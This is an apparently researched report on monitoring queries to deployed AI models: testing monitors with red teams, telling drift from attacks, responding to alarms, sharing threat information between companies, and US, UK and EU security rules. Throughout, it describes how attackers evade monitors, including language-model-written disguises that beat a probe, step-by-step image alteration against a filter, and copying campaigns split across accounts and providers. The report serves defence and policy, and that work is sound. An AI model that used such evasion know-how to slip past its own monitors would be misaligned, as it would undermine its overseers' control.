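Tests overestimate a monitor's performance when the simulated attacks don't try to evade it. Designers choose features and thresholds that separate known attacks from innocent traffic, so good results on those attacks partly reflect these choices. A real attacker who loses an account will suspect a monitor and try something else.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.4 per cent of attacks disguised with publicly known techniques, but 42 per cent when another language model had written a new disguise for each request. Its overall weighted error was only 2.6 per cent, so that figure alone would have given readers little idea of the weakness. Google says the findings have informed monitors it now runs on Gemini.

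An operator can test its monitor by asking a group of people, called a red team, to attack the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways past the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The testers found one serious weakness in the latest version in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation.

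The apparent improvement could be due to chance. If the new version were no better than the old one, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but there would be about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. Results also depend on who does the testing. No one in the paid programme found a single method that worked on every target question against an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

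Eykholt and colleagues think researchers have taken this kind of testing too far. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and only four on defences at two leading security conferences in 2023, and blamed reviewers who reject a defence because a hypothetical attacker might get around it. They also argue that learning how a company's private monitor works is difficult and likely to attract attention. This is a reasonable objection to demanding a perfect defence, but it doesn't justify skipping the test. An operator could use three red teams: one that knows nothing about the monitor, one that knows it exists and one that has read its design. Reporting their results separately would indicate how much the protection depends on secrecy.

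### Results on live traffic

Before relying on the monitor, the operator can run it on live queries without acting on its alarms. Anthropic did this with its latest safeguards between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a first check that used little compute passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier that used more, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05 per cent. The 0.05 per cent includes any real attacks, so it is not a false positive rate. The content filter would raise 500 alarms a day at that rate.

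Refusal rates on live traffic can differ from those on public data. Anthropic had set two earlier systems to refuse 0.1 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection. On its own traffic, one refused 0.073 per cent and the other 0.038 per cent. An operator that planned its staffing around the public data would have hired too many analysts in this case, and might hire too few if its live rate were higher than the public one.

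CrowdStrike's classifier needed infrastructure that wasn't ready, so the company first used 54 query patterns that the project had identified as suspicious. In live use, analysts investigated 81 alarms from 42 customers and judged 81 per cent of them real, close to the 84 per cent in testing. With so few alarms, the true figure could plausibly be between 72 and 88 per cent.

Drew and colleagues couldn't measure how many attacks the patterns missed, because analysts looked only at queries that had set off an alarm. Any operator has this problem, but can roughly estimate how many attacks it misses by having staff send test attacks through ordinary-looking accounts without warning the analysts, and by checking a random sample of accounts that never set off an alarm. But if only four accounts in 20,000 are hostile, a random sample of 200 would probably contain none.

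### When the number of alarms rises

A sudden rise in alarms may mean an attack, or it may mean that customers have begun to send different pictures. The way the alarms are distributed over accounts can help the operator tell which. Suppose the content filter's alarms double from 1,000 to 2,000 in a day. If false alarms are independent, the figures would look roughly like this:

| Cause | Accounts with any alarm | Accounts with two or more | Accounts with five or more |
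|---|---|---|---|
| None (a normal day) | 975 | 24 | 0 |
| Drift that affects all accounts equally | 1,903 | 94 | 0 |
| Attack from 4 accounts | 979 | 28 | 4 |
| Attack from 500 accounts | 1,451 | 524 | 0 |

The total increases by the same amount in each of the last three rows, so it doesn't distinguish them. The attack from 500 accounts never reaches the threshold of five, but it clearly raises the number of accounts with two or more alarms. Operators could usefully watch that number even if they don't investigate each account.

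Drift can affect only some marketplaces. If a popular new phone app saves several nearly identical versions of each photograph, all the alarms might come from the few marketplaces whose sellers use it, which would look much like an attack in the table. The log can help distinguish the two, because drift often begins on an identifiable date, such as an app's release, and the flagged pictures' scores vary widely instead of moving gradually towards the cut-off.

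The operator should also check the monitor for faults by replaying a sample of old innocent traffic. If the old queries now cause more alarms than before, the monitor has changed, perhaps because of a software update. If they cause the same number, the new traffic must be different.

Once the operator has established that drift is the cause, it can raise the threshold only in the specific circumstances that cause the false alarms. *Improving the Reliability of Anomaly Detection for Encrypted OPC UA Traffic* (2026), a study of industrial networks, takes this approach because a higher threshold can remove correct detections along with the false alarms. The content filter's operator could raise the threshold for pictures from the new app and leave it unchanged for all others.

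The operator can also update the baseline that the monitor treats as normal traffic. *IDSMorph* (2026), a study of malicious network traffic detection, found that a monitor with too few past examples was vulnerable to random variation, while one with too many kept outdated patterns and raised more false alarms as normal use changed. It recommends basing the length of the history on how long normal behaviour lasts, regardless of traffic volume. For the content filter, that might mean keeping a few weeks of history to follow fashions in photographs and a full year to cover the Christmas rush.

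Recent traffic may include an attacker's queries, so the operator should first investigate any accounts whose alarms the drift doesn't explain. If the new app causes 900 of the 1,000 extra alarms and the other 100 come from two accounts that don't use it, an analyst should investigate those two accounts first.

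## Responding to an alarm and sharing what was found

### From watching to suspension

An operator usually has to respond to an alarm before it knows whether the account belongs to an attacker. Mild responses are easier to reverse if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, but they leave a real attacker more room. The content filter's operator might choose among seven, listed here from mildest to strongest:

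| Response | Abuse it hinders | Cost to innocent users | What an attacker can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and watch | None directly, but it may expose linked accounts | Some loss of privacy | Nothing |
| Slow the account | Copying, flooding, long series of probes | Late answers | That a limit exists, unless the delay looks like ordinary congestion |
| Ask for stronger identification | Attacks that use many accounts | Paperwork, and exclusion for people without the right documents | That the account is under suspicion |
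| Return the label without the score | Score-based evasion, copying, membership inference | No way to rank doubtful pictures | That something has changed, because the score disappears |
| Fall back to a simpler model | Copying, and evasion worked out against the main model | More wrong answers | That the model has changed, if an old picture gets a new answer |
| Send pictures to a person | Evasion | Delay, and a stranger sees the picture | That a person is probably checking, because replies take minutes |
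| Suspend the account | Everything the account was doing | No service at all | That the operator has found the account |

When someone is copying a model, the operator can reasonably keep watching before it acts, because each answer helps the copier only a little. If the operator spends two more days looking for the rest of a rival's 200 accounts, the rival gets a fifth of the 100,000 answers it might need. Waiting would be a mistake with the knife seller, who needs only one picture to pass.

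With a limit of 10 pictures a day per account, that rival's work would take 50 days instead of 10, and the knife seller's forty attempts would take four days. An honest account of average size would have 40 pictures waiting at the end of the first day. The operator could delay only pictures that resemble recent ones, but an attacker could then use the delays to learn which alterations the monitor recognises.

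Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* lists stronger verification for educational, research and start-up accounts among Anthropic's responses to the copying campaigns of February 2026. Many students and small firms use such accounts legitimately, so they bear most of the inconvenience. If the operator asks every customer for identification before allowing a high volume of queries, customers can't infer from the request that they are suspected.

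Operators can also make the score less precise instead of removing it. If the filter reported only bands of 0.1, the knife seller who lowered his score from 0.95 to 0.93 would see "0.9 to 1.0" both times and not know that it had fallen. He would still notice when a picture moved into a lower band.

A simpler model makes more mistakes. If the main filter gets 2 per cent of pictures wrong and the simpler one 5 per cent, a marketplace that sends the simpler one 5,000 pictures a day would have 150 extra mistakes. The simpler model may also be easier to fool. The operator could therefore guard against evasion by publishing a suspicious account's pictures only if both models allow them, which would block more lamps but let no extra knives through.

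Comiter suggested human checking as the fallback for websites that rely on content filters. He cited the video of the 2019 mosque shooting in New Zealand. Facebook's software automatically removed 1.2 million of 1.5 million known uploads, and the company needed other techniques for the remaining 300,000. Having a person look at each of those for one minute would have taken 5,000 hours. Human review is practical for a few suspicious accounts but not for a very large number. It would also help a rival who is trying to copy the filter, because labels from people are probably better training data than the filter's own.

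Suspension affects everyone who depends on the account. If the knife seller uploads through a marketplace, the operator should ask the marketplace to stop that one user before it considers cutting off thousands of others. Suspending only part of a group of accounts also gives information to whoever controls them. A copier who loses 180 of 200 accounts can compare the surviving 20 with the rest and work out which payment cards or network addresses the operator missed. It is better to restrict the whole group quietly and then suspend all of it at once.

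### Plans and maps

The knife seller can make forty attempts in ten minutes if he tries four pictures a minute, so an analyst who first has to find out which manager may suspend an account will be too late. Some responses also need preparation. The simpler model has to be running already, reviewers have to be on shift, and the contract has to permit suspension. Comiter therefore wanted operators to decide in advance exactly what they will do, so that they can start as soon as an attack is discovered. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also favours written playbooks, tested escalation procedures and existing relationships with outside experts, though it offers no data on how much they help.

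Comiter would begin a response plan by asking how people who already cause trouble could benefit from attacking the model. For example, a social network that extremists have used to spread propaganda should expect altered uploads. Some plans involve physical action. If someone alters a stop sign so that driverless cars can't recognise it, police have to reach the junction at once, because passengers may have no time to intervene. Officers therefore need training to recognise that apparent graffiti may be an attack, and the police may need an agreement to exchange information with the companies that control the cars' software.

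The content filter needs a separate plan for each kind of abuse, because a response that works against one kind can make another easier. The plan for poisoning, for instance, would start with postponing Monday's retraining, which does nothing to stop evasion.

Comiter's other measure was a map of the datasets, models and tools that an organisation's systems share. He wanted staff to be able to see immediately, without further analysis, which other systems a compromise affects. Suppose the filter's operator has four products, some built on the same base network, a general image model that developers adapt to particular tasks:

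| Shared asset | Content filter | Phone version | Video filter | Advert checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Base network | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Client reports | Yes | Yes | No | No |

If false reports have corrupted the training data, staff need to check both the content filter and the phone version. If somebody extracts the model from a phone, the advert checker is also at risk, because the attacker can study its base network. An engineer might easily forget that connection during an incident.

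The map gives only a minimum list of affected products, because a picture that fools one model often fools another trained separately. Staff should therefore test any successful picture on all four products. The map would also be useful to an attacker, so the operator should protect it.

### One incident, from alarm to closure

The operator might handle an attack on the content filter as follows. The incident and deadlines are invented, and a company without staff on duty all day would need longer deadlines.

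| Time | Event | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:00 | Account A sets off its fifth alarm of the day. The software stops returning scores to it and holds any "allow" for a person to check. | Automatic | Immediate |
| 14:12 | An analyst opens the case and sees 20 versions of one knife photograph, with scores falling from 0.95 to 0.83. | Analyst | 15 minutes after the fifth alarm |
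| 14:25 | The analyst finds two more accounts. B shares A's payment card and sent the same knife. C shares A's network address and sent 50 pictures of another knife. | Analyst | None |
| 14:40 | A manager suspends all three accounts. | Duty manager | 30 minutes after the analyst's request |
| 15:30 | The developer who owns C appeals. | None | 7 days after the suspension |
| 17:45 | A reviewer restores C. | Somebody with no part in the suspension | 4 hours after the appeal |
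| Wednesday | Staff search the last 90 days and find that one of B's pictures passed on Friday, with a score of 0.79. | Analyst | One working day |
| Following Monday | The retrained filter blocks every saved version of the knife, and the manager closes the case. | Duty manager | Next retraining |

The analyst can apply any response except suspension alone. Suspension needs a second person because it does the most harm when it is wrong.

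Before anyone changes the system, the analyst saves the three accounts' log entries, the pictures that triggered the alarms, and the versions and settings of the filter and the monitor. Without those settings, nobody could reproduce the alarms after Monday's update. The analyst also records who made each decision and why, signs the record, and stores a copy where colleagues can't alter it.

The notice to C's owner mentions 50 nearly identical pictures of a knife, sent between 13:20 and 13:25, but not the alarm threshold or the other accounts. A vaguer notice would protect the monitor better, but an innocent developer wouldn't know what she had to explain.

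The developer replies that she was testing her upload software and sends the program, which resizes one stock photograph to 50 fixed sizes. The reviewer compares the program with the log and finds that the pictures arrived in the program's order regardless of the filter's results. An attacker learning by trial and error would choose each picture after seeing the previous result. The match isn't conclusive, because an attacker could prepare 50 disguised pictures in advance and send them in a fixed order. The reviewer also checks that the program only changes the picture's size and confirms that the developer's company exists.

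The reviewer restores the account, refunds the lost service and marks the alarms as false so that they count in the next test of the threshold. The developer gets a separate test account that accepts only pictures she has registered beforehand, because an attacker could use an unrestricted one to probe the filter. The suspension lasted about three hours and was probably avoidable, because a shared network address was the only link between C and the attacker. The manager could have kept C on the milder measures until its owner answered.

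Wednesday's search turns up Friday's picture, but the operator kept only its embedding because the picture set off no alarm. The operator can give the client the time and number of the query and ask the client to find the picture, take it down and send back a copy. Staff then add the copy to the training data with the correct label and test it on the other three products.

### What operators can tell each other

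The suspended knife seller can take his photographs to a competing filter that has no record of him. If that filter's provider is less careful, the seller can finish his experiments there and try the result on the first filter. Someone copying a model can also split the work among providers from the start. Collecting 20,000 answers from each of five providers takes only 40 accounts with average usage at each for ten days, and each provider sees only a fifth of the campaign.

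In July 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Stanford's cyber policy centre held a workshop on weaknesses in AI systems with experts from industry, academia, law and government. Most participants endorsed the recommendation that organisations using AI seek arrangements for sharing information about threats.

Deciding what to share is harder. Blacklight's fingerprints are useless to another company unless it has the same secret salt, which is risky to share. Embeddings from different networks aren't comparable either. The operator could send the knife photographs, which the recipient can process in its own way, or details of the attacker's accounts, which go out of date as soon as the attacker replaces those accounts. A description of the method stays useful longer. Knowing that sellers crop a picture in small steps and stop at the first "allow" would help another operator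 even if it never meets the same seller.

The best evidence that sharing works comes from the developers of large generative models. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving their monitoring. According to the Forum, the participating firms are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

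About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security weaknesses, safety procedures and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. They had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. The Forum says sharing has led to concrete improvements, but it gives no figures and doesn't describe any attack that sharing stopped.

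Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report, says that the three companies use the Forum to exchange information on attempts to copy their models. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the evidence Anthropic used to identify the companies behind the February campaigns included industry partners' reports of similar behaviour. Sharing therefore seems to have helped at least one company work out who was copying its model, though it is unclear how much it added to Anthropic's own records.

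The content filter's operator can't currently use this channel. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models.

### Government channels

In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a playbook for companies that voluntarily share information with it about AI incidents and weaknesses. MITRE, which maintains the ATLAS collection of attacks, runs an AI incident sharing scheme that circulates anonymised reports among contributors. Both come closer than the Forum to what a filter company needs, because they aren't restricted to the largest developers' models.

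The US government has also promised a dedicated AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). Similar centers already pass warnings between companies in industries such as water, finance and health care. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the job of setting it up to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the White House's cyber director. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (February 2026) quoted a senior CISA official who called the plan "a pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date. The center appears not to have launched by mid-November.

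The official wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's centre, argues for using the existing centres. That would be quicker, and a bank could report attacks on its fraud detector to the same people who receive its other reports. But a trick for getting past image filters might concern marketplaces, social networks and insurers, which are in different industries.

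A newer body, Gold Eagle, instead checks reports of software flaws found by AI, removes duplicates and helps to distribute repairs, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) described it at its launch in July as a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. Gold Eagle might have handled something like Proofpoint's leaked scores, but an altered photograph of a knife isn't a software flaw, and there is no patch to distribute for it.

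President Trump announced another body in October, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out that CISA, which wrote the playbook, had no visible part in the task force. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, says the task force met on 12 November and discussed how infrastructure operators might disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, but adopted no rule.

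### Why companies hold back

Competition law makes rivals wary of exchanging information. According to the Hindustan Times report, companies still share only limited information about copying because they are unsure what antitrust guidance permits. Their worry is understandable, since copying threatens their profits as well as security. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (September 2026) reported an antitrust suit over an alleged pact to slow AI development. The suit isn't about sharing threat information, but it gives company lawyers a new reason to be cautious about any coordination.

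The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is meant to remove some of the legal risk of sharing. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), it exempts companies from antitrust liability for exchanging cybersecurity information, and from liability for disclosing personal information related to a threat. This protection may not extend to every abuse of a model, because the law covers "cyber threat indicators". Someone who copies a filter through a paid account, for example, hasn't broken into anything, so a lawyer might doubt whether that account's details qualify.

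The law has also lapsed twice, from October to November 2025 and again early in 2026, and its latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that industry groups warn Gold Eagle depends on the law's protections. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate hadn't begun debating its own version by early November.

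Companies have lost another protected setting. Threat Beat's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) criticises the Department of Homeland Security for dismantling, in March 2025, a council where government and industry had discussed threats to infrastructure. The department later created a successor, but Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* says the new council's charter omits the liability protections that had given executives the confidence to discuss incidents in a group.

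Even with legal protection, a company may not want to admit that it was attacked. A marketplace that learns knives got past the company's filter might switch to another one. The Frontier Model Forum says companies will share less if voluntary sharing can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. Anonymous reports reduce the embarrassment but make it harder for the recipient to ask questions or judge whether the sender is reliable.

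Privacy is an obstacle to sharing partly because some suspects are innocent. When alarms come in bursts, the content filter might flag ten innocent accounts for every four hostile ones. If the operator shared that list before anyone had checked it, other providers might suspend the innocent users too. American liability protection also wouldn't settle the operator's duties under the GDPR or its contracts with the marketplaces.

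The operator can reduce the harm by sharing details only after a person has reviewed the case and by omitting names when a description of the method is enough. Recipients can examine a listed account themselves instead of suspending it just because another company reported it. The operator also needs a record of who received what, because if it had shared the developer's details before she won her appeal, it would have to ask every recipient to delete them.

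## Security protocols proposed and required for AI systems

### Comiter's compliance programme

Comiter wanted regulators to require query monitoring in some cases instead of leaving the choice to operators. In 2019 he proposed "AI Security Compliance" programmes to make attacks on AI systems less likely and limit the damage from those that succeed. He modelled them on the payment-card industry's security rules, which shops that accept cards must follow on matters such as how they store card numbers and who can see them.

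The first stage, planning, begins before anyone builds the model. The organisation carries out an "AI suitability test" of five questions. For the content filter, the answers might be:

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What value does the AI system add? | It checks a million pictures a day |
| How easy is it to attack? | Easy, because anyone can upload pictures and collect similar training data |
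| How much damage would an attack do? | Banned goods stay on sale until somebody reports them |
| What would it cost to do without AI? | Marketplaces would publish more banned goods or pay people to find them |
| Are there alternatives? | Human review, which would take about 2,800 hours a day at 10 seconds a picture |

The result is a level of AI use, anywhere from full autonomy to none. The filter's operator might let the model decide most cases and have people check the pictures it nearly blocked. If 10,000 pictures a day scored between 0.7 and 0.8, checking them would take about 28 hours of work a day. The check would catch a knife seller who stopped altering his photograph as soon as it passed the filter, but not one who kept altering it until it scored 0.3.

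Comiter thought AI was suitable for filtering extremist content on a social network, partly because nothing else might be able to handle the volume. At the other extreme, he pointed out that part of the US nuclear control system still used 1970s technology because newer computers would bring new security weaknesses.

Comiter's test makes organisations think about attacks before they come to depend on a model. But its questions have no weights, so two honest assessors could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether to use the model. The organisation also has a financial interest in the result, so Comiter wanted it to be able to justify its claims about the system's value to an outside auditor, and he wanted regulators to write specific tests for areas that need close supervision. Regulators might treat a company more leniently after an attack if it had made a genuine effort at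 the test. This gives companies a reason to do it, though they may treat it only as paperwork.

Organisations would apply the same questions to systems already in use. If a system was too easy to attack, they would have to update it promptly and, in some cases, take it offline until it was updated.

Planning also covers data. For each dataset, the organisation would ask whether an adversary could have manipulated it or knew it was being collected, how staff prepared it, and what errors or gaps it contains. The content filter's weekly client reports raise concerns on the first two questions, because knife sellers can submit reports and may guess how the operator uses them. Comiter also wanted organisations with critical systems to stop sharing training data by default, which conflicted with the US government's research strategy that called for agencies to share data openly.

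In the second stage, implementation, the organisation protects its datasets and models the way it already protects passwords, and improves its detection of break-ins and of attacks being prepared. The third stage, mitigation, requires response plans and maps of shared assets.

Attack formulation is the part of the programme that concerns ordinary queries, but Comiter didn't specify how well an operator must detect it. An operator could use a detector that raises its first alarm after a thousand similar pictures and still claim to comply. Some of the payment card rules are easier to audit because an assessor can check whether the card numbers in a database are encrypted, whereas someone has to probe the model to find out whether a monitor recognises probing.

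### Who would enforce it

Comiter would make compliance compulsory for government uses of AI and for companies that sell AI systems to the government. An agency could apply for a waiver if a successful attack on its system would have no effect. He suggested that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center run the military programme and that the Department of Justice make compliance a condition of some grants to police forces.

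In the private sector, the programme would be mandatory for high-risk uses and optional for low-risk ones, to avoid disrupting innovation. Congress could add the requirement to a law on social networks, transport regulators could apply it to self-driving cars, and the Federal Trade Commission could apply it to other consumer products.

Much therefore depends on which uses count as high-risk, and Comiter was inconsistent about content filters. He listed them among the high-risk private uses, but in his example of the suitability test, he judged that an attack on one would do little collateral damage. Companies would prefer the second view, and Comiter expected some to argue that they did not belong in the high-risk group.

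A supplier could also come under several regulators. If the content filter's operator sold the same model to a social network, a police force and a shopping app, it might have to satisfy three versions of the programme, because Comiter wanted regulators to adapt the rules to their own industries. That would make the rules more relevant to each customer, but the supplier would have to prove much the same things three times.

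The programme would require companies to make a reasonable effort to protect their models. Since nobody can protect a model completely, a successful attack would not by itself mean the company was at fault. Regulators would consider what the company had done before the attack, including whether it had carried out the suitability test and improved its detection.

Comiter acknowledged that security can conflict with openness. Researchers often check whether a model is fair by examining its data or querying it, and he cited models that help courts set bail. Publishing the data and opening the API also helps attackers. A monitor might flag a fairness audit as an attack, because the auditor may send many versions of one defendant's record that differ only in age or address. Comiter suggested restricting such audits to a trusted third party. This would keep the model's details private, but the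 public would have to trust whoever chose the auditor.

### Separate rules or existing ones

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, reported in 2021 that attacks on AI systems were already happening. *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (Dempsey, 2021) quotes the Commission's finding that companies and researchers had documented evasion, poisoning, model copying and the use of "traditional software flaws" against AI systems. The Commission called for dedicated red teams and for government agencies to develop a framework for how attackers might target their important AI systems and how to defend them.

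Public-facing predictive models face both attacks specific to machine learning and ordinary hacking, and people disagree about whether one set of rules can deal with both. Those who want separate rules argue that nobody can patch a model's weaknesses the way they would a software bug, and that an attack can look like normal use. An auditor who checked only the operator's firewall, virus scanner and login alarms could give the operator a perfect score, even though none of these tools would detect such an attack.

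Others would extend existing cybersecurity rules to AI. Dempsey, who had just written a working paper with Andy Grotto on policy on attacks against AI systems, argued that AI models are software and that their weaknesses are largely a subset of software weaknesses. Grotto and two other colleagues had told NIST to treat AI risks as extensions of other digital risks unless somebody proved otherwise.

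One reason for this approach is to avoid duplication. A lender may already have to show a bank regulator who can read its records and how it responds to incidents. Under a separate AI regime, it could have to answer the same questions, reworded. A small company might then spend its security budget on answering two sets of auditors instead of on a better monitor.

Another reason is that many attacks on AI systems exploit ordinary weaknesses like Clearview's misconfigured server, which general security rules already cover. An operator would be making a poor choice if it bought an excellent detector of altered pictures but left its model on an open server.

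Dempsey thought vulnerability disclosure schemes were a good place to start. A company invites outside researchers to report security flaws, then checks the reports and fixes the flaws in order of importance. CISA already required federal agencies to have such a scheme, and Dempsey wanted CISA to state that the requirement included AI systems.

This works well for a flaw like Proofpoint's leaked scores, which the company could fix. It is less effective for the content filter, because blocking one altered knife photograph doesn't stop the next. Honest researchers also have to probe the model to find such a picture, so the monitor may suspend them before they can report anything. The operator could give registered researchers their own accounts and compare their activity with what they said they would test.

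Dempsey recognised that his approach had a weakness, because people had treated AI as an exception to security rules for so long that many might not realise existing rules should already cover it. He and Grotto therefore recommended that officials assume existing rules cover AI and, at least in the short run, amend or interpret them to say so explicitly. They expected these clarifications to become unnecessary once people saw models as another type of software.

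CSET and Stanford's 2022 workshop reached a similar position. According to CSET, most participants endorsed a recommendation that researchers and companies "actively experiment" with extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI. This cautious wording leaves open whether the extensions will work. Most participants also wanted the agencies responsible for cybersecurity to clarify how AI fits into their rules. Dempsey co-wrote the workshop's report, so its agreement with his earlier article is not independent support.

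The participants saw no need at that time to amend anti-hacking laws to cover attacks on AI. The knife seller uses an account he is entitled to use, so prosecuting him for hacking may be hard, and the operator would have to rely mainly on its contract and its monitor. A broader law might help the operator, but it could also deter researchers who test models in good faith.

Most workshop participants also thought that developers and users of high-risk AI systems must prioritise transparency, which conflicts with Comiter's recommendation to keep critical systems' data and designs secret. An operator could partly satisfy both by publishing how often its monitor raises false alarms and how people can appeal, while keeping the monitor's thresholds private.

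The two sides partly agree. Comiter relied on existing regulators and on ordinary measures such as encryption, and Dempsey accepted that general rules should mention AI for now. RAND's recommendation to monitor and audit how people use customer-facing models can serve both purposes, because it applies to faulty access controls, a common weakness of websites, as well as to manipulated inputs.

Extending existing rules seems better than creating a separate regime, provided the extension names the abuses an operator has to look for. A company can satisfy a rule that only requires it to "monitor the system" with tools that will never detect those abuses. A separate regime would have the same problem unless it specified how to test the monitor.

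### Guidance from security agencies

The US National Security Agency wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance comes fairly close to describing the content filter's problem. It advises operators to log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and to set up automatic alerts. Intermediate states are values that a model computes on the way to its answer, such as the internal activity that Hall wanted to compare with activity in training.

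The agencies tell operators to watch for frequent or repetitive inputs, which could be automated attempts to compromise a model. They also want alerts for possible "oracle-style" attacks, which use a model's answers to work out how to defeat it. The forty knife photographs fit both descriptions. Someone copying the filter with varied stock photographs would not look repetitive, but the agencies separately mention attempts to extract data from a model or combine its answers.

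Some of the advice is that an operator should be able to block suspicious users immediately and, in a major incident, disconnect all incoming traffic. Disconnecting all traffic to the content filter would leave 20,000 accounts without the service. Clients would need to know in advance whether to hold their pictures or publish them unchecked during a shutdown. Publishing them unchecked would give an attacker a reason to provoke one.

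The guidance is mainly for organisations that run AI systems developed by somebody else, on their own premises or in a private cloud, such as a bank that installs a purchased fraud detector on its own servers. The content filter's operator is outside this main audience because it built its own model, but it can still use the advice on logging and alerts. The agencies expressly exclude organisations like the marketplace, which only use a system that another company runs.

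### NIST's extension of its general controls

US federal agencies must use NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and private companies may use it too. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that many organisations already have staff and procedures for applying these controls, and that they can manage AI risks with methods similar to those for other software. NIST is therefore extending the catalogue with "overlays", which adapt it to particular kinds of AI.

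The catalogue already includes SI-04(02), a control for automated, real-time analysis. It belongs to the standard set for systems of moderate impact, where a security failure could cause serious but not catastrophic harm. In its January 2026 outline, NIST says that for predictive AI, this control means monitoring tools should track all activity associated with the deployed model and identify attempts at poisoning and evasion. They should also detect unusual patterns in the model's responses that may indicate somebody is extracting information.

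The proposed explanatory discussion comes much closer to requiring query monitoring than the control's general title suggests. However, NIST proposes to change only this discussion, not the control's requirement. The organisation also decides which alerts matter and sets the thresholds for notifying staff.

NIST's outline describes 11 example controls in detail, six of which go beyond the moderate set. One of the six covers detecting activity that could overload the model, and another aims to stop information about the model and its training data from leaking through normal use. NIST lists nearly 50 more controls for possible inclusion, such as event logging, differential privacy and automatic control of the voltage supply. All the named controls come from the general catalogue, but NIST also asked readers whether AI needs new ones.

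The NIST overlay extends existing security controls, so adopting it takes little work only for organisations that already have those controls. NIST assumes that the reader has a security programme and has put the moderate set of controls in place. A start-up with ten employees and one image classifier may have neither, so it would have to do much of the general security work before the overlay was useful.

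For real-time monitoring, the outline refers to only one attack in NIST's taxonomy, although the text covers several. It gives the same reference for denial of service. NIST published the outline for discussion, so an assessor shouldn't treat it as a finished standard.

The public draft is late. NIST first hoped to issue it early in the 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025, then moved the target in its January outline to the third quarter, which ended in June. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists no public draft after the outline. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

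The October update changed the project's name after the White House issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" but doesn't require them to alter earlier documents. NIST's predictive AI overlay therefore now concerns "predictive SI". The new name doesn't change the controls, but anyone looking for official guidance has to search under both terms.

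NIST is also preparing a broader guide, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (preliminary draft, December 2025), which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes organisations should achieve, such as continuously monitoring their systems for harmful events, but does not prescribe how to achieve them. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, one of the Profile's three parts covers the security of AI systems that organisations adopt, such as those that balance the load on a power grid.

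NIST planned to publish a fuller public draft in 2026. The project page for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". The Profile could help managers decide who is responsible for monitoring, while the overlay would be more useful to the engineer setting up the monitoring.

### British and European rules

The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI then turned it into a technical standard. Under the code, operators "shall" log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents and fix weaknesses, and they "should" analyse the logs for anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour. An operator could therefore meet the "shall" provision on logging by keeping logs and reading them only after an incident.

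The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main security duties apply only to high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and screening job applicants. The list leaves out ordinary content filters, which Comiter would have regulated, and expressly exempts fraud detection from the entry on credit scoring. The EU has postponed the duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

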